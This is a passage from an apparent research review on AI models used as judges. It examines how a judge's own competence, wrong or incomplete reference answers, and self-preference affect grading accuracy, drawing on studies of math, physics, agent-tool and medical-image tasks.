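Giving a judge its own answer as the reference should make it more likely to grade by solving the question and comparing answers. In the pairwise test, this raised GPT-4o's κ from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. The derivation predicts both the rise and the fall.

On the questions they had answered wrong, the five judges had a κ between 0.02 and 0.23 in single grading. A judge that accepted only responses matching its own wrong answer would have had a κ below zero, so the five evidently didn't follow their own answers strictly. The annotators' standard may also have raised κ, because they rejected a response if any part of it was wrong. Some of the judges' "wrong" answers may therefore have had the right final figure and still been usable as an answer key.

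#### Wrong and irrelevant references

The researchers also tried references that people had edited to contain an error, references from unrelated questions, and GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed were correct. They tested these on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly and combined the results for all five judges.

| Reference | κ when the judge could answer | κ when it could not |
|---|---|---|
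| Expert's answer | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o's answer, confirmed as correct | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Answer to another question | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Expert's answer with an error added | 0.22 | 0.24 |

A confirmed GPT-4o answer worked nearly as well as an expert's, so the benefit comes mainly from the reference being correct. For judges that could answer the question themselves, a reference with an error in it (last row) reduced κ from 0.56 to 0.22, about the same as for judges that couldn't. Judges with a wrong reference mostly rejected right answers, although they sometimes recognised the error and overruled the reference.

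These results support a competence effect, with two reservations. The human annotators had the expert's answer and instructions to treat it as correct, so a judge shown the same answer would tend to agree with them even when that answer was wrong. The judges also date from 2024. Newer models would miss fewer of these questions, but we can't infer from that how well they would grade the ones they still missed.

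### Whether better solvers are better judges

If judges grade by solving the question themselves, whether a judge can answer a question should strongly predict whether it grades answers to that question correctly. Lin and colleagues cite two earlier studies that disagree about how closely the two abilities are related. Tan and colleagues found a strong correlation, while Zeng and colleagues found that the abilities are not necessarily aligned. Both studies compared averages over whole datasets, so Lin and colleagues also looked at individual questions.

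F1 is a poor measure for comparing how well a judge grades questions it can and can't answer, because it depends on how many of the candidate answers are right. It combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 of 89 as a judge on questions it had solved and 33 on those it had missed. Scores like these made the judges seem to depend heavily on knowing the answer. But a judge that accepted everything would get the same two scores, whatever it knew, if 80% of the candidates were right on questions it could solve and 20% on questions it couldn't.

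Lin and colleagues separated right candidate answers from wrong ones. Most judges did well on right answers, whether or not they had solved the question themselves, but much worse on wrong answers. Even Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% on wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions that they had solved. A judge that can find the right answer therefore won't necessarily use it when grading.

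The researchers then calculated the correlation between solving a question and grading it correctly, controlling for whether the candidate was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and none exceeded 0.5. On MMLU-Pro it ranged from 0.13 to 0.29. The judges clearly weren't solving each question first and accepting only answers that matched their own. A judge that did so would have a correlation of about 0.75 if it solved 70% of questions, *c* were 0.2 and half the candidates were right.

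When the researchers gave each judge its own answer as a reference, the correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, reaching 0.41 to 0.59 on MMLU-Pro. Using the reference improved grading only for judges that could answer more than about half of the MMLU-Pro questions. The derivation predicts such a threshold, but its position depends on the judge and the task, and Lin and colleagues don't expect it to be 50% elsewhere.

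The paper concludes that a model's ability to judge is "largely independent" of its ability to answer. The evidence does not support a claim that strong. A judge that accepts nearly every answer will be correct about the right ones whether or not it can solve the question, which leaves little room for a correlation between judging and answering. The results show that these judges made little use of their ability to answer the questions, and that a different prompt changed this.

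### Judges with a false solution

Giving a judge a false reference solution is similar to having it work out the wrong answer itself, but keeps the question and the answer being graded the same. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested newer models this way in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. The judges marked 1,151 answers by GPT-3.5 to physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks. Three people had also marked every answer. Each judge marked the answers with no solution, with the true solution, and with a false one containing a mechanical error, such as a reversed sign or a number ten times too large.

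The table gives the average error as a percentage of the marks available. The three people's marks differed from their majority verdict by 5% on average.

| Judge | No solution | True solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 8% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12% | 7% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 7% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19% | 11% | 37% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11% | 10% | 38% |

With the false solution, every judge's error was roughly two to three and a half times as large as with no solution. Many of the largest errors came from judges giving almost no marks to correct answers. On answers that deserved full marks, the average error with a false solution ranged from 29% to 60%. A judge that required answers to match the false solution would have given most of these answers no marks, so the judges didn't follow it completely. They still ranked the answers in roughly the right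 order. Claude's rank correlation with the human marks fell from 0.82 with no solution to 0.72 with the false one.

Yeadon and colleagues interpret this as judges deferring to the supplied solution instead of checking the physics. However, the prompt told the judges to compare each answer with that solution and to mark strictly, so they were partly following instructions. The study also did not test whether the judges could solve the questions themselves, so it shows how much a wrong solution harms grading but not how often a judge would produce one.

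Lee, Hwang and Kang (2026) found the opposite in *Judging Against the Reference*. When they replaced the correct name in a reference answer with a wrong one, judges often disregarded the reference if it conflicted with their training, and the usual changes to the prompt did not prevent this. The kind of question may explain the difference. A model may have a firm memory of who wrote a novel, but it has to calculate the current in a circuit, and the physics judges had to give a mark without writing out any working. If that's the reason, judges should resist false references on facts they know well and follow them on calculations, but neither study tested this.

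A correct reference can also mislead a judge if it leaves out acceptable answers, so it can replace missing knowledge only when it determines which answers are right. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges given only a list of reference answers wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a larger effect for article summaries, where many different answers are acceptable. When a judge that already had the article also received a reference summary, its false alarms rose from 31% to 70%.

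### Making the same task harder

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) varied the difficulty of the task instead of the information available to the judge. Its 3,808 tasks require an AI agent to call software tools in the right order, such as looking up a customer's contract before renewing it. Each request has easy, medium and hard versions. The harder versions are vaguer, but the correct sequence of calls is the same in all three.

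Five models attempted the tasks. Six judges scored the attempts 0, ½ or 1 on each of four criteria, including choosing the right tools and putting them in the right order. A program scored the same attempts against the correct sequence. Alignment here is 100% minus the average gap between the judge's score and the program's.

Every judge's alignment fell as the requests got harder, and it fell about 1.5 times as much when the judge did not have the correct sequence. For example, when QwQ-32B judged attempts by Llama 3.3 70B, its alignment fell from 96.6% to 87.5% with the correct sequence and from 95.6% to 84.4% without it.

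On hard requests without a reference, the six judges were almost equally good, although they ranged from a model with 20 billion parameters to some of the strongest available at the time. Verma and colleagues report that all six had an alignment of 77% to 82%, and describe this as a ceiling that a more capable judge can't overcome. In their detailed results, the ceiling depends on which model's attempts were scored. Alignment was 69% to 73% for the weakest model's attempts and 83% to 85% for Llama 3.3 70B's. For any one model's attempts, the judges differed by no more than about 4 points.

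Leniency could produce this pattern. When judges had no reference, their prompt set full marks as the default. A judge that always gave full marks would have an alignment equal to the average score the program gave, so its alignment would fall on harder requests and be lower for weaker models, and every such judge would get the same result. When the researchers changed the default to half marks, average alignment rose by 5.6 points for the weakest model's attempts but by no more than 1 point for the three strongest models'. They take the small gains as evidence that task difficulty limits how high alignment can go. The gains for weak models' work show that the prompt matters too, but these results don't establish whether the judges could have done the tasks themselves.

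The study also tested false references by giving some judges the correct sequence for a different task. A judge that compared the attempts with this sequence would have marked nearly everything wrong, and its alignment would have collapsed. But QwQ-32B's alignment on hard requests stayed between 84% and 85% with the right reference, the wrong one or none. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 84.6% with no reference and 78.9% with either the right or the wrong one. Verma and colleagues call this anchoring, but Gemini seems to have become stricter whenever it had a reference, whether right or wrong.

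This differs from the physics results, probably because the false physics solutions looked right. *No Free Labels* fits this explanation. Its results suggest that judges that can answer the question may be misled more by a nearly correct reference than by an irrelevant one. Their κ fell from 0.56 to 0.47 when the reference was an answer to another question, and to 0.22 when it was a relevant answer containing an error.

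### Noticing the error and still giving the marks

A judge that accepts a wrong answer may have noticed the mistake and treated it as minor. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found examples of this in four judges' marking of 224 high-school students' exam answers. The judges had a reference solution and a marking scheme for each of the 14 problems, so they didn't need to find the answers themselves.

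Each AI judge matched the expert's mark on at most 38% of the answers, and the judges were off by two or more points on 26% to 49%. A second person who marked 50 of the answers matched the expert on 82% of them and was never off by two points.

In one answer about a trigonometric function, the student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x*, twice the correct value. Gemini 3 Pro labelled this a "Major Error" but gave credit for the later steps because they followed logically from it. It awarded 11 out of 14, while the expert awarded 2. In another answer, about a sequence, the student checked only the first few terms instead of proving the general rule, and made a mistake in a sum. Gemini identified both faults and awarded 10 out of 14, compared with the expert's 5.

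Mao and colleagues conclude that the difficulty in these cases is less in finding errors than in deciding how many marks to deduct for them. They reviewed the 64 answers on which Gemini was off by at least two points, and attributed the largest group, 26, to how severely to punish a mistake. They attributed another 20 to gaps in logic and 18 to missing or unconventional working. When Gemini was told to verify the work before scoring, its share of large errors rose from 29% to 35%.

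Both examples come from a small set of one judge's verdicts, which the researchers chose to illustrate large disagreements. A judge may also name an error without understanding its consequences. The trigonometry student went on to prove an inequality about the wrong function, and an examiner who fully understood that might not have called the later steps valid. Still, Gemini's explanations make it unlikely that it gave high marks simply because it didn't know the answer.

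A similar difference in standards could have lowered agreement in *No Free Labels*. The annotators had to reject a response if any step was wrong, but the judges were only asked whether the response was correct. A judge could have noticed a faulty step and accepted the response because its conclusion was right. This can't easily explain why the same judge agreed less with people on questions it had answered incorrectly, unless more of the responses to those questions had minor faults. Researchers could test this by reading the judges' explanations for the wrong answers they accepted. A judge that mentions the error but accepts the answer anyway has standards that are too low, while one that doesn't mention it probably failed to see it.

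### Which experiments separate ability from difficulty

The table shows how each experiment deals with the problem that a judge's missed questions are usually harder than the ones it solved.

| Comparison | Did the judges attempt the questions? | Is difficulty held constant? |
|---|---|---|
| Krumdick and colleagues: solved and missed questions | Yes | No |
| Krumdick and colleagues: with and without an expert's answer | Yes | Yes, with the same questions, responses and judge |
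| Lin and colleagues: solving and grading each question | Yes | Partly, by adjusting for whether the candidate was right |
| Stephan and colleagues: easier and harder datasets | Yes | No |
| Yeadon and colleagues: true and false solutions | No | Yes, with the same questions, answers and judge |
| Verma and colleagues: easy and hard requests | No | No, they vary it on purpose, and the candidates change too |

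The comparisons that hold question difficulty constant vary the reference answer, not the judge's ability. GPT-4o's κ on questions it missed rose from 0.16 to 0.81 when it was given an expert's answer, which shows that the responses could be graded and that GPT-4o lacked something the expert's answer supplied. It doesn't show that a more capable judge would have graded them well without the reference. Difficulty is also unlikely to explain the weak correlations that Lin and colleagues found, because hard questions would impair both solving and grading, which would strengthen the correlations.

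A direct test would compare how judges that solved a question and judges that missed it grade the same response. Krumdick and colleagues had five judges grade the same responses, and Lin and colleagues had eleven, so both datasets probably contain many responses graded by both kinds of judge, but neither paper reports the comparison.

Some evidence indicates that such a test would find a smaller effect than the split between solved and missed questions suggests. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examined right answers that judges without reference answers rejected at a strict setting. Most of the other judges also rejected 61% to 88% of the right answers that a given judge rejected, compared with 16% to 36% of those it accepted. The judges may all lack the same knowledge, or some right answers may look wrong. Either way, judges share most of these errors, so replacing one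 judge with another of similar ability would leave many of them in place.

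## Why AI judges favour their own and similar answers

An AI judge often scores its own answers above equally good answers from other models, a tendency researchers call self-preference. The judge's competence matters here because a gap in knowledge that led it to a wrong answer may also keep it from detecting the error.

### Four explanations

An AI judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, which is not bias. The judge may also recognise its own text, in the limited sense that it can tell its answers from other models' more often than chance, and favour them for that reason. It may also find the text easy to predict, and judges may rate predictable text as better than it is. Finally, the judge may miss a mistake in an answer because it would make the same mistake itself.

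Researchers can test an explanation for this preference by having the judge compare its own answer with another that matches it on the feature the explanation cites. If the explanation is right, the judge should no longer favour its own answer.

| Explanation | What to compare the judge's own answer with |
|---|---|
| It is better | An equally good answer |
| The judge recognises it | The same answer, reworded so that the judge no longer recognises it |
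| The judge finds it predictable | An equally predictable answer |
| The judge makes the same mistake | Another model's answer with the same mistake |

If a judge favoured answers only because it recognised its own writing, other models would not benefit. Answers from models that resemble the judge, such as those from the same developer, would also benefit if it favoured wording it finds predictable or missed mistakes it would make itself.

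Researchers measure predictability by perplexity. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If the *N* tokens of a text had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*N*)

For a text of three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing between four equally likely tokens. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, because it wrote them by picking tokens to which it gave high probability.

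### Perplexity, then and now

Some early automatic graders scored a text by the probability a language model assigned to it. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2024) tested such metrics on summaries and found that they favoured those written by the same underlying model, as expected, since a model tends to assign high probability to its own output.

Ordinary AI judges only state a verdict, so any influence of perplexity is less obvious. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' verdicts on chatbot answers with people's. The models rated low-perplexity answers higher than people did, whether or not they had written them. The researchers concluded that familiarity rather than authorship was the underlying cause of self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) suggested instead that models favour answers they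 recognise as their own. In their experiments with news summaries, the better a model could identify its own summaries, the more it preferred them. Both studies used tasks without checkable answers, so it was hard to rule out that the preferred answers were better.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used two tasks that a program can check. Twelve models wrote answers and then graded all the answers against rubrics, which are lists of yes/no criteria. A criterion in the first task might be that the answer contains no commas, while in the second it is that a piece of code passes a particular test. The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often each judge marked them as met. They divided this rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A judge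 that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5.

In the first task, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most were too close to 1 to rule out chance. The ratios for code were often larger, including 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5 graded 97% of the code criteria correctly, so its high ratio probably reflects how rarely it passed other models' failures. That ratio is also based on a small number of errors.

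Subtler mistakes by strong models could also raise these ratios. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. The fourth group, with the answers that were easiest to grade, had no GPT-5 cases to compare. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 among the answers hardest to grade, so difficulty may explain much of its apparent self-preference.

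Nine of the judges had public weights, so the researchers could calculate each answer's perplexity for each judge, a measure of how unpredictable the answer was to that judge. They then compared only answers from the quarter with the lowest perplexity for that judge. If perplexity fully explained the favouritism, the ratio should have fallen to about 1. It was 1.48 for code and 1.03 for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria. HealthBench is a weak test, however, because the nine judges' ratios there averaged about 1 before matching.

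Some self-preference therefore remains after matching on perplexity, at least for code. But the matching was coarse. Even within the lowest-perplexity quarter, a judge's own answers may have been more predictable than the others, so familiarity could account for some of the remaining 1.48. The other three quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers for a reliable comparison.

The researchers also asked the judges whether they had written each answer. For code, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own answers that they claimed and 0.72 for those they did not. This fits the recognition account, but a judge may instead be more likely to claim an answer because it considers the answer correct.

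Recognition cannot explain another result. GPT-oss-120B was 6 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models, but 9 times as likely to pass failing code from GPT-5, the only other OpenAI model in the study. GPT-5's errors may have been harder to spot, or the two models may make similar mistakes.

Not all models favoured their own answers. On HealthBench, two Llama 4 models were stricter with their own failures than with other models' failures. But GPT-5, after adjustment for its general leniency, scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five judges did, a difference that could change its place in a ranking of leading models.

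### Justified and harmful self-preference

A judge that is good at a task should often prefer its own answers, because they are often right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, measured how much self-preference this justifies. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics problems, multiple-choice factual questions and short programming tasks. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, because judges sometimes favour whichever answer comes first.

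Better solvers preferred their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 across the three tasks. They were also better at choosing the right answer when only one of the two was right (0.71 to 0.90). In mathematics, when Qwen2.5-72B or Llama-3.3-70B preferred its own answer in such a pair, its answer was right about 97% of the time.

This figure may make the judges look more discerning than they are. Suppose a strong model competes in 100 pairs where only one answer is right, and the right answer is its own in 95 of them. It can vote for itself every time and still be justified in 95% of its votes. The cases where the judge was wrong and its opponent was right are more informative. Chen and colleagues call a vote for the judge's own answer in these cases harmful self-preference.

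Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answer in 86% of these cases in mathematics and 73% on questions of fact, compared with overall rates of voting for itself of 55% and 52%. Other strong models showed a similar pattern, and the researchers concluded that stronger models are more biased when they are wrong. The 86% is an average over seven opponents, though, with rates of 100% for five of them, 53% for GPT-4o and 50% for Mistral-Small. A weak opponent seldom solves a problem that Qwen2.5-72B misses, so some of the 100% rates must come from a handful of cases.

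Another, more basic problem with calling these votes self-preference is that the judge had got the question wrong, so it may have been unable to tell which answer was right, regardless of who wrote each one.

### Testing the judge on another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control by having the judge repeat the comparison with another model's wrong answer in place of its own.

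Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, which a reference model has found. The judge answered 15 and a third model answered 18. The judge gives its own answer a 50% chance of being better than 12, and the third model's answer a 45% chance. It would vote for almost any wrong answer to this question about as often as its own, so self-preference explains only the 5-point difference. Someone who saw only the first comparison would think the judge strongly favours itself.

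The measure is therefore the average, over questions where the judge's answer was wrong or inferior, of:

P(vote for own answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong or inferior answer)

The reference answer is the same in both comparisons. When several other models had also failed, the researchers averaged over them. They reran four earlier studies this way, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. The table gives some of the results in percentage points, with the middle column calculated from the other two.

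| Judge and task | Votes for own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9 | 37.6 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, questions of fact | 53.9 | 51.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1 | 34.1 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, questions of fact | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, following instructions | 43.5 | 20.6 | +22.9 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 |

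Roytburg and colleagues report that evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. After they accounted for this uncertainty, about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

This average combines very different judges. Where a judge voted for the other model's wrong answer more often than its own, the control explains more than 100% of its self-preference, which raises the average. But over half of Gemma-2-9B's measured self-preference on instruction-following remained after the control, as did more than a third of Qwen2.5-72B's in mathematics, though the mathematics result is based on only 20 cases. The larger Qwen models still showed some self-preference on nearly every task, so Chen and colleagues' finding that stronger models are more biased when wrong partly holds.

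GPT-4's result probably exaggerates in the other direction. The replacement summaries came from models such as Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3. An AI judge had rated these summaries below the reference summary, but they may still have been better than GPT-4's own. For tasks without a right answer, the control cannot ensure that the two inferior answers are equally good.

The control may also remove more than uncertainty. If the third model in the example had answered 15, the judge might have favoured that answer because it shared the mistake, and the control would have subtracted that preference along with any guessing. The researchers checked this by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. On average across mathematics, facts and code, Llama-3.3-70B still preferred its own version by 13 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 12 and Qwen2.5-72B by 8. The other eight judges showed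 no preference for their own versions. Something besides the shared mistake must affect the three large judges' verdicts, such as the wording or the reasoning that led to the mistake.

Even where the control removes all of the self-preference, the verdicts are still wrong. The control shows that most of these errors happen because the judge cannot solve the problem, which is a competence effect whoever wrote the answer, so they would remain if the judge graded only other models' work.

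No one has run quite the same test on newer models, but Pombal and colleagues made a similar comparison on HealthBench. They took criteria that both GPT-5's answer and another model's answer had failed, according to a majority of five AI judges. When judging these criteria, GPT-5 was 1.46 times as likely to pass its own answer as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 1.30 times as likely to pass its own as GPT-oss-120B's. Some self-preference seems to persist even in a much stronger judge, though these figures depend on the panel being right.

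#### Reasoning before the verdict

If inability causes most of the bad votes, judges should do better when they reason before deciding. Chen and colleagues found that they did. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B voted for its own wrong answer in 71% of cases when it gave an immediate verdict and in 56% when it first wrote out its reasoning. A version trained to reason at length voted for its own wrong answer in 35% of cases, but these were different cases because it was judging its own set of answers.

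With the new control, reasoning helped less consistently. It reduced Llama-3.3-70B's excess preference for its own answers to factual questions from 23 points to 10, but Qwen2.5-7B's excess in mathematics rose from 9 to 19. In the rubric study, more reasoning made GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more accurate without lowering their self-preference ratios. Reasoning may help a judge solve the question but still lead it to repeat its own mistake.

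### Similar models make similar mistakes

If shared mistakes matter, judges should be generous to any model that tends to make the same mistakes as they do. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with a measure of how far two models' answers agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if they have nothing else in common. The measure, κₚ, corrects for this as Cohen's κ does, by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most agreement beyond chance that is possible.

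For multiple-choice questions with *m* options and two models with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂:

chance agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*m* − 1)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option.

Suppose two models each get 60 out of 100 four-option questions right. By chance, they would agree on a fraction 0.36 + 0.16/3, or about 0.41, of the questions. Suppose both are right on 45 questions and both are wrong on 25, including 20 where they choose the same wrong option. They then agree on 65 questions, so κₚ is about 0.40. If they had chosen the same wrong option only 5 times, κₚ would be about 0.15. An older measure, based only on whether each model was right, would give the same similarity score in both cases. The full version of κₚ also uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its first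 choice.

Nine judges graded answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions without seeing reference answers. Judges accepted a higher share of answers from models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this could be because capable models resemble capable judges and also give better answers. After adjustment for the models' accuracy, the correlations were 0.35 to 0.65, and all nine were statistically significant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% compared with 41%.

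Shared mistakes would produce this result, because a judge that compares answers with its own will accept more wrong answers from models that make the same mistakes. Similar writing styles could also contribute, since models with similar training may share both mistakes and style. The researchers also found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve, which makes it harder to avoid the problem by using a different model as the judge.

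#### What shared mistakes cost

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge helps when it filters another model's answers. If a system keeps generating answers until the judge accepts one, with no limit on attempts, its final accuracy will equal the share of accepted answers that are right. The verifier gain is this share minus the model's accuracy without a judge.

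Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 answers right. If a judge accepts 54 of the right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones, accuracy among the accepted answers is 54/74, or 73%, a gain of 13 points. If the judge makes many of the same mistakes as the model and accepts 36 of the wrong answers, it accepts 90% of both the right and the wrong answers, so accuracy stays at 54/90, or 60%.

The study tested 21 judges on nine sets of problems, including logic puzzles, mathematics and general knowledge. Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other model families. Gains also shrank as the judge's own answers became more similar to those of the model it was judging. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

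Some of this bias would occur even without shared mistakes. A strong solver that judges its own answers has to find a strong solver's errors, which Zhou and colleagues found much harder to detect than a weak model's. It also has less room to improve. The models that gained least from judging themselves, such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, often checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for older models. A model that misses an error when checking its work is likely to miss it again when judging the answer.

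### Medical images and a judge's own errors

To isolate the effect of a judge's own errors, researchers need to hold constant how lenient the judge is and how convincing the errors are. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verification Mirage* with six small models that can interpret images. The models answered questions such as which organ a scan shows or which side a finding is on, drawn from five collections of medical images. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh session, with the image but no reference answer.

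The judges accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. They also accepted most right answers, and their discrimination was only 0.04 to 0.19, depending on the collection. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and collection, they accepted wrong answers more often than they rejected right ones.

To check whether these figures reflected only general leniency, the researchers had all six models judge all 20,394 wrong answers with authorship hidden. Their statistical model allowed for each judge's general leniency and for how readily judges accepted each model's errors. The remaining effect, own-error dependence, is a judge's greater tendency to accept a wrong answer when it made the same error itself.

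All six judges were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. The odds of acceptance were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high, depending on the judge. At an odds ratio of 2.32, a judge that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 78% of its own. At 8.53, it would accept about 93%.

#### Separating own errors from general self-preference

A judge that favours all of its own answers would also produce odds ratios above 1. To test for this, Jin and colleagues assembled 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, judges accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right ones. The 7.1-point difference suggests that the preference is stronger for wrong answers, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 12.0.

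The difference also varied a good deal between judges. It was 26 points for Gemma-4 and close to zero or negative for three others, including MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio in the main test.

Even the 10.5 points may have little to do with authorship. A judge that uses its own answers as the answer key will accept all its own right answers but reject other models' right answers to questions it got wrong. It would appear to favour its own right answers without recognising them or taking authorship into account.

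#### Solving the question again

The researchers next hid the wrong answers and had the models solve the same questions again. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. In a closer analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, 75.7% of new attempts repeated the error, 16.0% were wrong in another way or unclear, and 8.3% were right.

Solving the question first therefore failed as a way for judges to check their own answers. Judges that did so and then compared the two answers accepted 83% to 95% of their own wrong answers, more than judges that simply gave a verdict. The earlier solve-and-compare calculation predicted that a weak judge would be too strict because it assumed that wrong answers seldom match, but they usually do match when a model checks itself.

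Better access to the image did not help much either. When a similar image replaced the original, judges still accepted 66% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 70% of the right ones. Marking the relevant part of the image made judges accept fewer answers, both right and wrong, but did not clearly improve their ability to tell the two apart.

#### How MirageCheck works

The repair method, MirageCheck, tests only the point in dispute instead of seeking a second opinion on the whole question. It uses the same model throughout and checks only answers the judge has already accepted, such as one that places a shadow in the left lung.

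1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again without seeing the candidate, and this time says the right lung. A step without access to the image turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as which side the shadow is on.
2. **Measure.** A fresh session receives the image and the neutral question, but neither answer, and records what it observes.
3. **Bind.** Another step receives the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, and chooses the answer that the observation supports. If this is not the candidate, the judge withdraws its acceptance.

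Across the five collections, MirageCheck reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 73% to 40%. The best competing method, in which the judge describes the image before it sees the candidate, accepted 59%. (The abstract gives the improvement over that method as 14.6 points, but the results table implies 19.4.)

The reduction had a considerable downside. The reported balanced accuracies imply that the share of right answers accepted fell from about 84% to 62%. Discrimination therefore rose only from 0.11 to 0.22, and it did not improve on the collection with the hardest questions.

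MirageCheck was more useful for preventing a loss of accuracy than for finding right answers. When the models revised their answers over five rounds using their own verdicts, their average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with ordinary checking. With MirageCheck, it ended at 41.3%.

### How far judges reward what they could have produced

Most of these results can be explained without assuming that judges favour answers because they wrote them. In most of Roytburg and colleagues' tests, smaller judges voted for another model's wrong answer about as often as for their own wrong answer. The clearest exceptions are larger models, some of which preferred their own version of an answer even when another model had made the same mistake. Recognition of their own answers or familiar wording may well contribute to this preference.

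There is better evidence that judges accept the kinds of mistakes they would make themselves. It comes from three different types of study, which looked at similarity between models, gains from filtering, and the medical models' verdicts on one another's errors. Judges also graded similar models generously, so the effect is not limited to a judge's own text.

Differences in method may explain why the small medical models strongly favoured their own errors, while Roytburg and colleagues found little self-preference in small judges. The medical judges saw one answer at a time, whereas Roytburg and colleagues' judges always had a better answer to compare with the wrong one, which may have drawn attention to the mistake. Roytburg and colleagues' control also counted mistakes that the judge shared with other models as uncertainty. The medical study compared a judge's errors with all the errors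 of other models, most of which the judge may not have shared.

None of the studies fully separates the effect of shared mistakes from that of familiar wording. Doing so would require pairs of wrong answers, one written by the judge and one by another model, that make the same mistake and have the same perplexity for the judge, meaning it finds them equally predictable. If the judge accepted both equally often, and more often than equally predictable answers with different mistakes, the likely cause would be gaps in its own knowledge.

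## Scoring a model that is better than its judge

A judge that accepts its own mistakes can also mark down a better model for avoiding them. Suppose a judge answers 60% of a set of questions correctly, and grades by solving each question and accepting only answers that match its own. A copy of the judge would score 100%. Another model answers 90% of the questions correctly, and its errors are independent of the judge's. Both are right on 54% of the questions (0.6 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 4% (0.4 × 0.1), so the better model scores between 54% and 58%, depending on how often their wrong answers match.

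Models' errors are rarely independent, though, and a strong model usually gets right most of what a weaker one gets right. Suppose the 90% model is right on all of the 60% of questions that the judge gets right. The judge marks those answers correct, but it marks the model wrong on the 30% that only the model gets right. On the last 10% both are wrong, and the judge marks the model correct whenever they make the same mistake. The model's score is therefore between 60% and 70%.

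The table extends the example to yes/no questions, where two wrong answers always match.

| True accuracy | Score if the model is right wherever the judge is | Score if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (copy of the judge) | 100% | – |
| 70% | 90% | 54% |
| 80% | 80% | 56% |
| 90% | 70% | 58% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

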